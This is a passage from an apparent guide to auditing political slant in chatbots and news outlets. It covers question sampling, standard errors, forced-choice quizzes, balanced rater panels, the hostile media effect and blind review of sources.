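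The critic is right that opposing a war of conquest is poor evidence of left-wing slant, because most Republicans would oppose it too. But the critic applied the exclusion rule after the Post's results were public, and 30% is an arbitrary threshold. A position that a quarter of Republicans hold is hardly fringe, yet the rule would drop a question about it. A threshold of 20% or 40% could leave different questions and produce a different result. Publishing the results at several thresholds would have been safest.

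#### What slant remained

The replication still found some leftward slant in GPT-5.5. On the 19 remaining questions, 81.1% of its answers included arguments from both sides, but under stricter scoring 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left. In a separate score for overall leaning, 67.4% were left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. Claude was more balanced, with 29.5% of its answers showing some leftward preference and 81.1% scored as even-handed overall. GPT-5.5 therefore behaved a little like the imaginary chatbot that explains both sides and then recommends the Democratic policy.

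These stricter scores are less certain than the left-only counts because language models produced them. The critic used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, made by the same two companies as the models under test. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, which is good evidence that it can recognise a left-only answer, but the Post had no labels for subtler preferences. The critic had the two graders score each other's work and reviewed some answers by hand, but both graders could still misplace the centre in the same way.

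The replication seriously weakens the claim that ChatGPT usually gives only the left-wing case. It weakens the comparison between the two models much less, because GPT-5.5 gave more left-only answers than Claude at every stage.

### How much 30 questions can show

Even with 30 perfectly worded questions, the result would depend a good deal on which questions happened to be chosen. If they were a random draw from all the political questions an auditor might have asked, another draw would give a somewhat different percentage. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a share p from n questions, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a share of 80% from 30 questions, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 percentage points. A rough 95% range extends two standard errors either way, from about 65% to 95%.

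An auditor who asks each of 30 questions five times still has a sample of 30 questions, not 150. If a model always opposes the death penalty, the auditor learns nothing about its views on immigration by asking about the death penalty four more times. Treating the repeats as new questions would give a standard error of about 3 points, less than half the true figure.

If B is the variance between questions and W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, then the variance of the overall score with n questions and m repeats of each is (B + W/m)/n. Adding questions reduces both terms, but adding repeats reduces only the W term. Repeats are still useful because they show how consistent a model is, but they can't make up for having too few questions.

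Switching off the randomness in a model's answers doesn't help much either. When Debevc and colleagues did something close to this in their analysis of questionnaire answers, the total uncertainty stayed roughly the same for the more capable models. The answers varied less under a fixed prompt but became more sensitive to small changes in it. An audit with one wording and no randomness can therefore look more precise than it is.

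With only 30 questions, small gaps between models mean little. Claude's 43% and Grok's 40% differ by one question, 13 against 12, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek differ by three. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, 24 questions against two, is far too large to be due to chance. Since all the models answered the same questions, an auditor can compare two models more precisely by counting the questions on which they differed.

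Claude gave no left-only answers on the 19 questions that remained after the exclusion rule. If each question reliably gets the same kind of answer whenever it is asked, that result is still compatible with left-only answers on about 15% of similar questions.

Estimating a share of 80% with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 400 different questions. The Swedish study's 148,000 texts cover only 107 issues, and the number of issues is more relevant than the number of texts for a claim about political issues in general.

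The formula also assumes that the questions are a random sample, which they are not, so it cannot account for a list with too many questions of one kind. Dropping 11 questions moved GPT-5.5's left-only share by 18 points, more than twice the 7-point standard error.

### Forced-choice questionnaires

Auditors can avoid writing their own questions by using an existing quiz, usually the Political Compass Test. Every model gets the same propositions, each with four possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement, so nobody has to interpret an essay. The test is easy enough to run that Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI quizzes chatbots every day.

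The test's makers don't publish its scoring formula. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and working out how each answer changed the result. They found that 18 propositions count towards the economic score and 43 towards the social one. The remaining one, about restricting monopolies, counts towards neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, but the social score by only 0.47, so a few odd answers distort the economic score more.

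The order of the options also affects the score. Unless auditors rotate them, a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of the social axis, even though its answers don't reflect a view on authority.

#### How stable the results are

Debevc and colleagues used 14 languages, and changing the language often shifted the positions of the open models they tested by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on axes that run from −10 to +10. Letting a model write out an answer before choosing an option also changed its position.

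The smallest model scored near the centre, but only half of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, which is what chance would produce. About 70% of the answers from the largest model in the same family did. The small model's answers probably didn't depend on the propositions at all, while the large model had a fairly consistent lean.

A less formal experiment found more stability. In *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, Antipov (2026) reports that Unslop, a small laboratory that builds detectors for AI-written text, gave the test to 16 models 30 times each. It then ran the test 30 more times with the propositions reversed, and also shuffled their order. Fifteen models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter throughout, and their scores varied by only 0.2 to 1.2 points between runs. The experimenter, identified only as Viktor, warned that the work was not fully rigorous.

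The two results are compatible. A shift of half a point changes a model's exact coordinates, but won't move it out of its quarter if it starts several points from the border. Unslop also tested larger commercial models, which probably respond to the propositions more consistently than the smallest open ones. The evidence supports the claim that most current models land in the left-libertarian quarter of this test, but not a ranking of two models half a point apart.

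Grok 4.5 was the exception. It gave consistently free-market answers in about half of its runs and consistently left-wing answers in the other half. Its average was slightly left of centre, which described neither half. An auditor who ran the test only once would have reported that Grok was left-wing or right-wing, depending on which kind of run they happened to get.

#### What the quiz has to do with ordinary answers

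Even stable results can depend on which quiz is used. Brookings gave seven chatbots both the Political Compass and the Pew Research Center's 16-question political typology quiz. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since earlier testing, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Gab's Arya was the most conservative model on the Political Compass and fell in the most right-wing group on Pew's quiz, but its successor or a later version gave mostly left-only or two-sided answers in the Post's test. Arya's answers also differed between attempts on 42.5% of the questions.

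The researchers told each chatbot to choose one of the listed options and repeated the demand up to five times if it refused. Most complied after one or two reminders. Gemini kept refusing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said that it was choosing arbitrarily because the researchers insisted. An arbitrary choice still gets a score, although it is weak evidence of how the model would discuss the subject with a user who hadn't demanded a one-word answer.

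Convovo's election test has the same problem. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the full counts. The team asked each model about 479 races, three times each, for a total of 1,437 answers per model. GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375. The headline figures, 97% Democratic for GPT and 92% Republican for Grok, exclude these refusals and the few answers that named other candidates. With all answers included, the figures are 75% and 66%.

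Both sets of figures are correct. The higher ones show which party a model favours when it picks one, and the lower ones show how often it recommends that party's candidate to a user who asks this way, so a forced-choice audit should publish both.

### Rules for a prompt set

Auditors should start from questions that people ask language models. Chat logs are the best source, but where companies won't share them, auditors can collect questions from volunteers or surveys. The set should include direct policy questions, requests for candidates' positions, and requests for help with writing. A few hundred different questions are more useful than thousands of repeats, and auditors should base the standard error on the number of questions.

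Most of the questions should concern live disputes, on which substantial numbers of people in both parties disagree. Auditors need to decide how to test for such disagreement before they run any models, using polls where they exist. Questions that fail the test can stay in the audit, because it is useful to know how a model discusses conquest or banning trade unions, but auditors should report those results in a separate table. An audit in another country needs its own list of questions.

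Each topic needs neutral and slanted wordings. In one of OpenAI's liberal prompts, quoted by KnowTechie, the user asks why conservatives "weaponize 'family values' to strip women of rights". A matching conservative prompt should be equally hostile. OpenAI's models did worst on emotionally charged prompts, so an audit with only neutral wordings would have missed most of their faults. Using only charged wordings would have exaggerated how often users encounter those faults. Publishing the results for each wording separately avoids both problems.

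The main run should use the settings an ordinary user gets, with no word limit and no added system prompt. If auditors have to use the developer interface, they should repeat a sample of the questions in the consumer app. They can then change the settings one at a time to see what each does. When Convovo turned off web search and also listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Because Convovo made both changes at once, we can't tell from that run which one made Grok refuse.

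## Assembling a politically balanced panel

When one person scores the articles or answers, that person's politics can affect the scores. AllSides moved The Bulwark from Lean Right to Left when it replaced a single reviewer with a panel. A balanced panel gives equal weight to raters from the left, the centre and the right, so that no side decides the result alone. Ad Fontes and AllSides both use balanced panels, but the panels differ in size and in whether the raters talk before settling on a score.

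### Two panel designs

Ad Fontes assigns three analysts to each article, one from each political group. The analysts meet on Zoom for two-hour shifts, and one of them acts as facilitator. As Otero and colleagues describe it, each analyst reads the article alone, scores it for bias and reliability, and writes notes that cite the text. The facilitator then shows all the scores together. If the scores are within eight points of each other on both scales, the company averages them. Otherwise, the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores. If the scores still differ by more than eight points on either scale, the article goes to a second panel.

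Suppose three analysts give bias scores of −20, −12 and −8. The highest and lowest scores differ by 12 points, so the analysts discuss them. If the analyst who gave −20 accepts that a harsh phrase was a quotation and changes the score to −16, the gap shrinks to eight points and the discussion can end. The average moves from −13.3 to −12.

The eight-point rule misses smaller gaps, even systematic ones. If right-leaning analysts scored every article six points further left than their left-leaning colleagues, that gap alone would never trigger a discussion. Ad Fontes does keep statistics on each analyst's average scores, which should reveal such a pattern.

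For podcasts and television programmes, the facilitator plays the episode to all the analysts and pauses it for discussion before they score it. The analysts have therefore already influenced each other before anyone compares scores.

AllSides uses six to nine reviewers for a full Editorial Review, with equal numbers from each side, and three for a small-group version. Reviewers look through the outlet on their own and privately decide where it belongs. They then meet for "discussion and persuasion", after which each gives the outlet a numerical rating. AllSides averages these ratings so that each political group counts equally. The panel can change the result only if everyone present agrees.

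At that last stage, the reviewers may also consult AllSides' public survey of the same outlet, especially if it conflicts with their own rating. This is sensible if the panel wants the best single judgement, but AllSides also counts the survey separately when it sets the final rating. If the panel has already adjusted its rating towards the survey result, the two will wrongly appear to be independent evidence.

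In the newer Editorial Review Survey, which AllSides used for The Bulwark, six reviewers score the content separately, without meeting, and can add comments on where they saw bias. This produces six independent scores, which the older method doesn't. AllSides introduced the survey in February 2026 so that it could review more outlets more often.

### Who gets a seat

A panel is balanced only if its organisers have sorted people correctly. AllSides has its reviewers rate themselves with its own quiz. Ad Fontes relies heavily on analysts' own sense of their politics, and checks it against a questionnaire on 23 political topics and against public quizzes such as the Political Compass and Pew's typology. Its analysts also say which political group they think their colleagues belong to. Several checks are wise because people can misjudge themselves and quizzes can disagree, as the Political Compass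 and Pew's typology did when Brookings gave both to Grok. Peer placement can also mislead, because colleagues probably compare each other with the rest of the team, so a moderate could look right-wing on a team that leaned left.

A single liberal or conservative label also describes many people badly. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans their positions on four issues each from a list of 20. Many gave both liberal and conservative answers. Views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with people's place on the main liberal-conservative divide.

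The centre seat on a panel might go to an analyst who supports unions, opposes abortion and wants stricter immigration rules, or to one with mild views on all three. The two would probably react differently to an article praising a strike, but the panel would count as balanced with either of them.

Ad Fontes requires its analysts to live in the United States, follow politics and have some education beyond high school. Most of the 40 active analysts have at least a bachelor's degree, which most American adults don't, and half have a graduate degree. The most common backgrounds are journalism, teaching and library work. A right-leaning librarian and a right-leaning machinist may read an article about a factory closure quite differently, but the panel probably includes only the librarian.

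Training narrows the range of views further. New analysts train for 30 to 35 hours, and their scores count only once "significant outlier scores are rare". This removes careless raters, but it could also remove careful ones who notice things that others miss. Either way, the remaining analysts will agree with each other more, but that doesn't prove their scores are right.

AllSides acknowledges that a panel may include a moderate Democrat but no progressive, or a traditional conservative but no libertarian. This is partly why it asks readers for feedback, which doesn't directly change a rating but can prompt another review.

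### What discussion does to the scores

Discussion is useful when one rater has missed something. An analyst reading quickly may not notice that an article never quotes the politician it accuses, or may take a sarcastic line literally. A colleague can point out the mistake in a minute, and the analyst can then correct the score.

It can also help raters apply a scale in the same way. This matters particularly at AllSides, which avoids a formal scoring rubric because fixed weights can mislead. In its example, a neutral photo scores 0 and a wildly sensational headline scores 8, and the average of 4 understates how biased most people would find the piece. Without a rubric, though, reviewers have to decide for themselves how much a headline should count.

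Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement before it. Three people who independently score an article −10 have each reached that score on their own, but if two of them moved to −10 after listening to the third, the three scores may reflect only one person's judgement.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, studied what happens when reviewers of science grants discuss whether their scores fit their comments. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) summarises the results on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. Agreement among reviewers was initially 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within each panel, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Each panel seems to have settled on its own way of scoring, so an applicant's result depended on which panel got the application.

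Ad Fontes's shared training and detailed categories probably make this less of a problem for news ratings, but agreement within a panel can't rule it out. Checking would require two panels to score the same articles independently.

Discussion between raters can make a score look more precise than it is. If three raters each have a typical error of 6 points, and their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is 6/√3, or about 3.5 points. If discussion pulls their ratings together, giving their errors a correlation of 0.5, but makes none of them more accurate, the typical error of the average rises to 6 × √((1 + 2 × 0.5)/3), or about 4.9 points. This happens even though the typical spread between the raters falls from 6 points to 6 × √(1 − 0.5), or about 4.2. In practice, discussion also corrects mistakes, so overall it could make the average more or less accurate.

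Panels can keep both benefits by recording every rater's score before and after discussion. The first scores show how much the raters agree, and the second can serve as the rating. Ad Fontes's procedure for articles already produces both sets of scores. The company reports a standard deviation between analysts of about three points, but separate figures for before and after discussion would be more informative.

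### How partisans see the same content

The best-known evidence that politics affects what raters see comes from an experiment on television news. In September 1982, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and people argued over how much responsibility Israel bore. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network coverage. Of the students, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed.

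The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each side thought the same programmes were biased against it. This tendency is now called the hostile media effect, which Stray and colleagues describe as widely replicated.

The pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students even disagreed about what the programmes contained. Pro-Israeli students estimated that 16% of references to Israel were favourable and 57% unfavourable, while pro-Arab students estimated 42% and 26%. The groups also had different standards of fairness. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted for what the students thought they had seen, the groups still disagreed about how biased the programmes were.

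The neutral students averaged 3.8, much closer to the pro-Israeli group. Vallone and colleagues advise against concluding from this that the coverage really was somewhat anti-Israeli. American opinion generally favoured Israel, so students who considered themselves neutral might have leaned that way without realising it. The neutral students who knew most about the conflict gave ratings about midway between the two sides. A panel's centrists therefore have a point of view too, and organisers shouldn't use their ratings to decide which of the other two groups is right.

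The experiment also shows why equal weighting matters. A plain average across all 144 students is 3.9, largely because pro-Israeli students outnumbered pro-Arab ones by more than two to one. Weighting the three groups equally gives 4.5. The plain average depends much more on who happened to take part, though neither number measures how biased the coverage was.

Partisans who rated themselves as better informed saw more bias against their side. This is a concern for Ad Fontes, which recruits people who follow politics closely, though the training it gives them may counteract the effect.

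The effect doesn't always appear. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers surveyed 160 registered voters by telephone, and 66% said the media had been fair. Among those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers had Carter and Reagan supporters rate specific articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants felt strongly about either candidate. The effect seems to require an issue people still care about, and most questions in a political audit involve one.

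#### The Washington Post survey

AllSides found a milder partisan difference in a December 2024 survey, in which 761 people rated articles without knowing which outlet had published them. People on the left placed The Washington Post at Center, while those in the centre and on the right placed it at Lean Left. The overall score was −1.01, barely outside the Center range. When a score is this close to the boundary, the label can depend on the mix of raters, and a panel drawn only from the left would have rated the Post Center.

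Respondents' politics made less difference for outlets with a clearer lean. Every group in the survey placed Breitbart at Right and the Associated Press at Lean Left, although AllSides kept its rating of Left for the Associated Press because of earlier reviews. A politically balanced panel matters most for content near the boundary between two categories.

#### What raters have heard

Raters may also arrive expecting bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people were told that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Among those who weren't told this, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them. Being told increased this belief in both parties, and among those who were told, the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. The bias that partisans report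 may therefore come partly from what they have heard about a source, which is one reason to hide its name from them.

### The Westwood, Grimmer and Hall study

The Washington Post later took its questions from a 2025 study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford. According to Polarization Research Lab, the study's 10,007 American participants each made 18 paired judgements of the partisan slant in answers to 30 political questions, for a total of 180,126. The 24 models came from eight companies and dated from May 2025 or earlier, so the results don't describe the versions people use today.

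The questions covered subjects such as transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Respondents also suggested other questions, and the researchers added some of them to the study. When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that it should be abolished because human life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw it as left-leaning.

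*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents perceived nearly all the models as slanted on 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second strongest, among both Democrats and Republicans. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

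Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Republicans saw a slant even in Google's and DeepSeek's models, so those models' neutral average ratings don't mean that each party thought they were neutral.

The study's most persuasive finding is that Democrats also mostly reported a left-wing slant in the models' answers. If Republicans alone had reported one, the hostile media effect could have explained the whole result, but that effect should make Democrats see the answers as neutral or right-leaning.

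The researchers then tested a later set of models, released by late summer 2025. In the Free Systems essay, Hall reports that respondents now saw Grok, xAI's model, as the furthest left, and that Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left-wing slant. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models for which Hall gives separate results by party. The later Grok 4.7, however, mostly chose Republicans in Convovo's 2026 election test.

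#### The neutrality instruction

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. Respondents saw less slant in the new answers and rated them higher in quality. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. With this instruction, a Google model's answer on the death penalty included strong arguments for both sides and a note that the states remained divided.

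The neutral answers also used words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance" more often, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from covering both sides and how much from sounding cautious. An auditor could test this by adding the same words to one-sided answers and checking whether raters then consider them less slanted.

#### The researchers' caveats

Hall told Harrison that people may see a factually correct answer as slanted, that neutral answers can reinforce the status quo, and that neutrality is "not a panacea". The researchers doubt that respondents were mistaking plain facts for slant, because most of the questions are about values and members of both parties saw slant on many topics. That argument is reasonable for a question about the death penalty, but it wouldn't apply to an audit with many questions about vaccines or election fraud. The researchers present perceived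 slant as one criterion among several.

Hall says surveys on this scale are also too expensive to run regularly. He discloses paid advisory work for Meta, which builds language models, and for a16z crypto, and says neither role relates to this research.

### Grouping raters by issue

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall compared raters by party, while Stray and colleagues grouped theirs by their position on the issue under discussion. Before reading an answer about the minimum wage, for example, participants said whether they wanted to raise it to $15 an hour. This separates the two sides even when a Republican supports the rise or a Democrat opposes it. But asking first may remind people which side they are on, so auditors might do better to ask after the answer has been rated.

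The participants rated answers to 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts, without knowing which model had written them. Five newer models answered in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote answers that argued for only one side, and balanced answers with a short paragraph for each. The table shows average approval from 0 to 1, where 0 means people strongly disagreed that they approved of the answer and 1 means they strongly agreed:

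| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Conservative argument only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal argument only | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Four of the five models were more popular with the liberal side, which fits the earlier study. Grok's overall scores from the two sides were nearly equal, but the gap between them varied widely by topic. The liberal side liked its answers more on abortion, and the conservative side liked them more on deportation and transgender athletes. On school vouchers, most models' usual answers were more popular with the conservative side.

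Approval and perceived slant are different measures, since a refusal to answer might have no slant and still annoy everyone. But when Stray and colleagues also asked whether answers were fair or biased, those ratings closely tracked approval. People who call an answer biased may partly mean that they don't like it.

The fairness ratings are the best argument for a balanced panel. On average, people rated an answer that argued only for their own side as at least as fair as one that presented both sides. A panel of like-minded raters could therefore pass a completely one-sided model as fair. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

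### What balance can correct

A balanced panel works best when partisan errors are equal and opposite. Suppose the correct score for an answer is −2. If left-leaning raters give it 0, centrists −2 and right-leaning raters −4, the errors cancel and the average is correct. If right-leaning raters give it −7 instead, the average is wrong, at −3, even though the panel is just as balanced.

A politically balanced panel can't correct an error that all its groups share. An answer with a plausible but invented crime statistic could fool left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters equally, and their agreement would make the answer look better than it is. Checking the figure requires someone who knows the subject or has time to look it up.

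AllSides' results show that balanced groups can disagree for reasons other than politics. Its December 2024 survey of the public put the technology magazine WIRED at −0.31 and The Washington Times at 0.04, both Center. Balanced panels then rated WIRED Left and The Washington Times 2.57, which is Lean Right. The panellists have training in spotting bias, and for WIRED they concentrated on its political coverage. AllSides moved WIRED to −4.07 and left The Washington Times at 2.00, so both published ratings were closer to the panel's view than to the public's. This is hard to reconcile with AllSides' aim that its scores reflect the average judgement of all Americans.

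A panel of three people can't represent a country. Suppose 30% of right-leaning Americans would call an answer neutral and the rest would call it left-wing. If a panel has one right-leaning rater, chosen at random, there is a 30% chance that the rater holds the minority view. The chance that every right-leaning rater holds it falls to 9% with two such raters and to under 3% with three. Real panellists aren't chosen at random, so even a larger panel will over-represent the kind of person who applies for the job.

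Auditors of language models can avoid relying on the same few raters. If nine people, three from each group, rate each of 400 answers from one model, the audit needs 3,600 ratings. About 200 people are enough if each rates 18 answers, as in the Westwood, Grimmer and Hall study. The auditor can group them by their position on each issue, collect every score before the raters discuss the answers, and publish each group's average separately.

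## Hiding the source from the raters

A politically balanced panel can misjudge an outlet if its members rate the outlet's reputation instead of its text. CBS News made Bari Weiss its editor-in-chief in October 2025, and media commentators soon complained that the network was turning right-wing. Media Bias/Fact Check's *CBS News* now scores it +2.2, or Right-Center, and cites "leadership influence under Bari Weiss", although it finds the straight news reporting "largely low-biased". In December 2025, AllSides had 382 people rate CBS News's online content without telling them the source. AllSides' *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025) reports an average of −1.52, or Lean Left. Democrats, independents and Republicans all put it in that category.

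In blind review, raters don't know which outlet or model produced the content. This makes them judge the text itself, but it also withholds information that can matter. For example, part of Media Bias/Fact Check's case was that CBS had withheld a *60 Minutes* report critical of the government, and raters can't detect a withheld report by reading published articles.

### How much the name matters

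The polling company Gallup and the Knight Foundation built a news website to measure how an outlet's name affects readers' trust in its articles. Gallup/Knight Foundation's *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018) describes the first experiment, in which 3,432 people rated the trustworthiness of articles from seven outlets on a scale with a top score of 5. The site randomly assigned each person to see the articles with or without the outlet's name, and with or without a picture.

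Across all participants, naming the outlet lowered trust by only about 0.15 points. The overall effect was small partly because Democrats and Republicans often moved in opposite directions. These are the averages for people who saw no pictures:

| Outlet | Democrats, name hidden | Democrats, name shown | Republicans, name hidden | Republicans, name shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 3.86 | 4.30 | 2.86 | 2.16 |
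| Associated Press | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.02 | 2.58 |
| Fox News | 3.26 | 2.10 | 3.31 | 3.95 |
| Breitbart | 2.70 | 1.22 | 2.83 | 3.63 |

Democrats and Republicans trusted Fox News articles almost equally when the outlet's name was hidden, but their ratings were 1.85 points apart when it was shown. For New York Times articles, they already differed by a full point with the name hidden, and showing it roughly doubled the gap.

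The results for smaller groups are less dependable. Independents trusted Breitbart less when they saw its name without a picture, but more when they saw its name with one. It's hard to think of a reason for that, so it may just be noise.

A second experiment ran from July to November 2020, during the presidential campaign. Gallup/Knight Foundation's *NewsLens 2020* (2021) reports 27,623 ratings of articles from 11 outlets. For the blind group, the site also replaced any mention of the outlet inside the article with a placeholder. Partisans who saw the names rated outlets on their own side 1.37 stars higher than outlets on the other side. In the blind group the gap was 0.51 stars, so the names accounted for 0.86 stars, or 63% of the 1.37-star gap.

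Nearly all of that came from opposing outlets, which averaged 3.63 stars when unnamed and 2.83 when named. (One sentence in the report reverses this, but its charts are clear.) Ratings of friendly outlets barely changed.

Both experiments measured trust or quality, so they are only indirect evidence about slant. An outlet's name can be a good reason to distrust an article if the outlet has often been wrong, but it is a much worse reason to call that particular article slanted.

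Source names affect language models' judgements too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's answers. Gemini preferred its own answers 45.3% of the time without labels, but only 11.3% of the time when the labels correctly named the models. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Grok 2 agreed less with statements when told that Grok 2 had written them. Auditors should therefore hide source names from automated graders as well as from people.

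### AllSides' Blind Bias Survey

Mastrine, Weinzierl and colleagues (2023) describe how the source was hidden in *August 2023 Blind Bias Survey Results*. Three staff members, one Lean Left, one Center and one Lean Right, collected 12 items per outlet: the five most prominent homepage headlines on each of two days, and one article on each of two major national stories. More recent surveys use ten items. Staff cut each article to its first 100 to 150 words and removed logos, photographs, reporters' names and mentions of the outlet.

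Respondents rated their own politics with AllSides' quiz. They then read articles on one topic from three outlets meant to show the range of American news: CBS News (Lean Left), The Hill (Center) and National Review (Right). Next, they saw each outlet's items together on one page and gave the outlet one score on an 11-point scale. AllSides averaged the scores within each of five political groups, then averaged the five group averages and converted the result to its scale from −9 to +9.

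The three reference outlets are a weak point. AllSides was "very confident" in their ratings, but in the December 2025 survey The Hill scored −1.15, which is Lean Left and close to CBS News's −1.52. The three also run from Lean Left to Right, so a respondent who assumes they span the full range may put the middle too far right and see ordinary reporting as left-wing.

In the May 2026 survey, AllSides recruited 350 of the 643 respondents from its own audience and a nationally representative sample of 293 through SurveyMonkey. Respondents rated Vox (−1.97), The Free Press (0.07) and Straight Arrow News (1.16), as well as The Bulwark and Reason. Those on the left considered Vox Center, while those on the right considered it Left.

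AllSides admits that these surveys give raters only a small snapshot of an outlet, without photographs or a long run of coverage. A longer survey would help, but more people would give up before the end. Raters can't tell from ten items that an outlet has spent six months on one party's scandals and ignored the other's.

Results also vary a good deal between blind surveys. One in May rated The Free Press as Center, but AllSides' *Has CBS News’ Bias Moved Right Under Bari Weiss’ Leadership?* (2026) reports that other recent blind surveys had rated it both Right and Lean Left.

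The missing photographs may matter less, because pictures made almost no difference to average trust in the first Gallup and Knight experiment. An unflattering photograph of a politician could still slant a particular story.

Mastrine and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents could cheat, since nobody supervises them. Anyone who pastes a headline into a search engine will probably find the outlet.

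### Blind and open scores for the same outlet

In AllSides' editorial surveys, the panel sees full articles in their original format, so the source is visible. Otero and colleagues describe no step that hides the source from Ad Fontes's analysts, and the source of a television programme would be hard to hide from people watching it.

AllSides has both blind and open scores for several outlets:

| Outlet | Blind survey | Open panel |
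|---|---|---|
| CBS News | −1.52 | −1.92 |
| The Washington Post | −1.01 | −1.63 |
| The Washington Times | 0.04 | 2.57 |
| Associated Press | −3.72, then −2.03 | −2.67 |
| The Bulwark | −6.57, then −1.60 | −3.57 |

The surveys and panels use scales of different lengths, but AllSides draws the line between Lean Left and Left at −3 on both. The open panel scored the first three outlets further from the centre. Seeing the names might explain this, but the panellists were also trained to spot bias and saw different material. For the Associated Press and The Bulwark, the two blind surveys differ from each other more than either differs from the panel. The choice of articles may therefore matter at least as much as whether raters can see the name.

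AllSides came closer to a direct comparison in an early experiment, described in *Updating Our Media Bias Ratings*. Ten people read three unattributed articles each from NPR, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Beast and Politico, while two staff members reviewed the same outlets with the names visible. But the staff members were fewer, looked at far more material and took the blind results into account. To isolate the effect of the name, AllSides would have to give identical articles to two randomly chosen groups and name the outlet for only one of them.

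AllSides often orders an open review when a blind result conflicts with its existing rating. One America News scored 2.06, or Lean Right, in AllSides' *February 2023 Blind Bias Survey* (2023), but AllSides kept its rating of Right after a small panel reviewed it. That August, blind respondents put The Wall Street Journal at −2.76, but a panel kept it at Center, reasoning that the survey had happened to include left-leaning articles.

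Both decisions may have been correct. But if only surprising blind results are rechecked, by people who can see the name, an outlet's reputation can influence its rating again. AllSides doesn't always do this. For example, it moved The Post Millennial from Lean Right to Right after a blind score of 4.65. Before they see any scores, model auditors should decide which results they will recheck, and include some unsurprising ones.

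### Recognising a model by its style

Removing the name doesn't always hide the source. When AllSides included its own news stories in the 2023 survey, it also took out section headings such as "Key Quotes", because its readers might have recognised them. Raters might likewise recognise a language model from recurring features of its responses, even without its name.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written an answer: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They then altered the answers in various ways and trained the classifier again on each altered version:

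| What the classifier saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |

Either the wording or the formatting alone reveals which model wrote a response. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on".

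The classifier learned from about 10,000 answers per chatbot, but newer language models need no such training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked who had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of texts from eight other companies. Even the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, almost never identified the exact version of a recent model. This limitation doesn't help an auditor much, because people's expectations about slant mostly depend on the company or chatbot, not the version.

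People reading a few answers in a survey would probably do much worse than this. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day might still recognise its answers, and a single scorer can learn the models' habits while scoring. The Washington Post's reporter had to read 900 answers from six models.

### What to remove and what to keep

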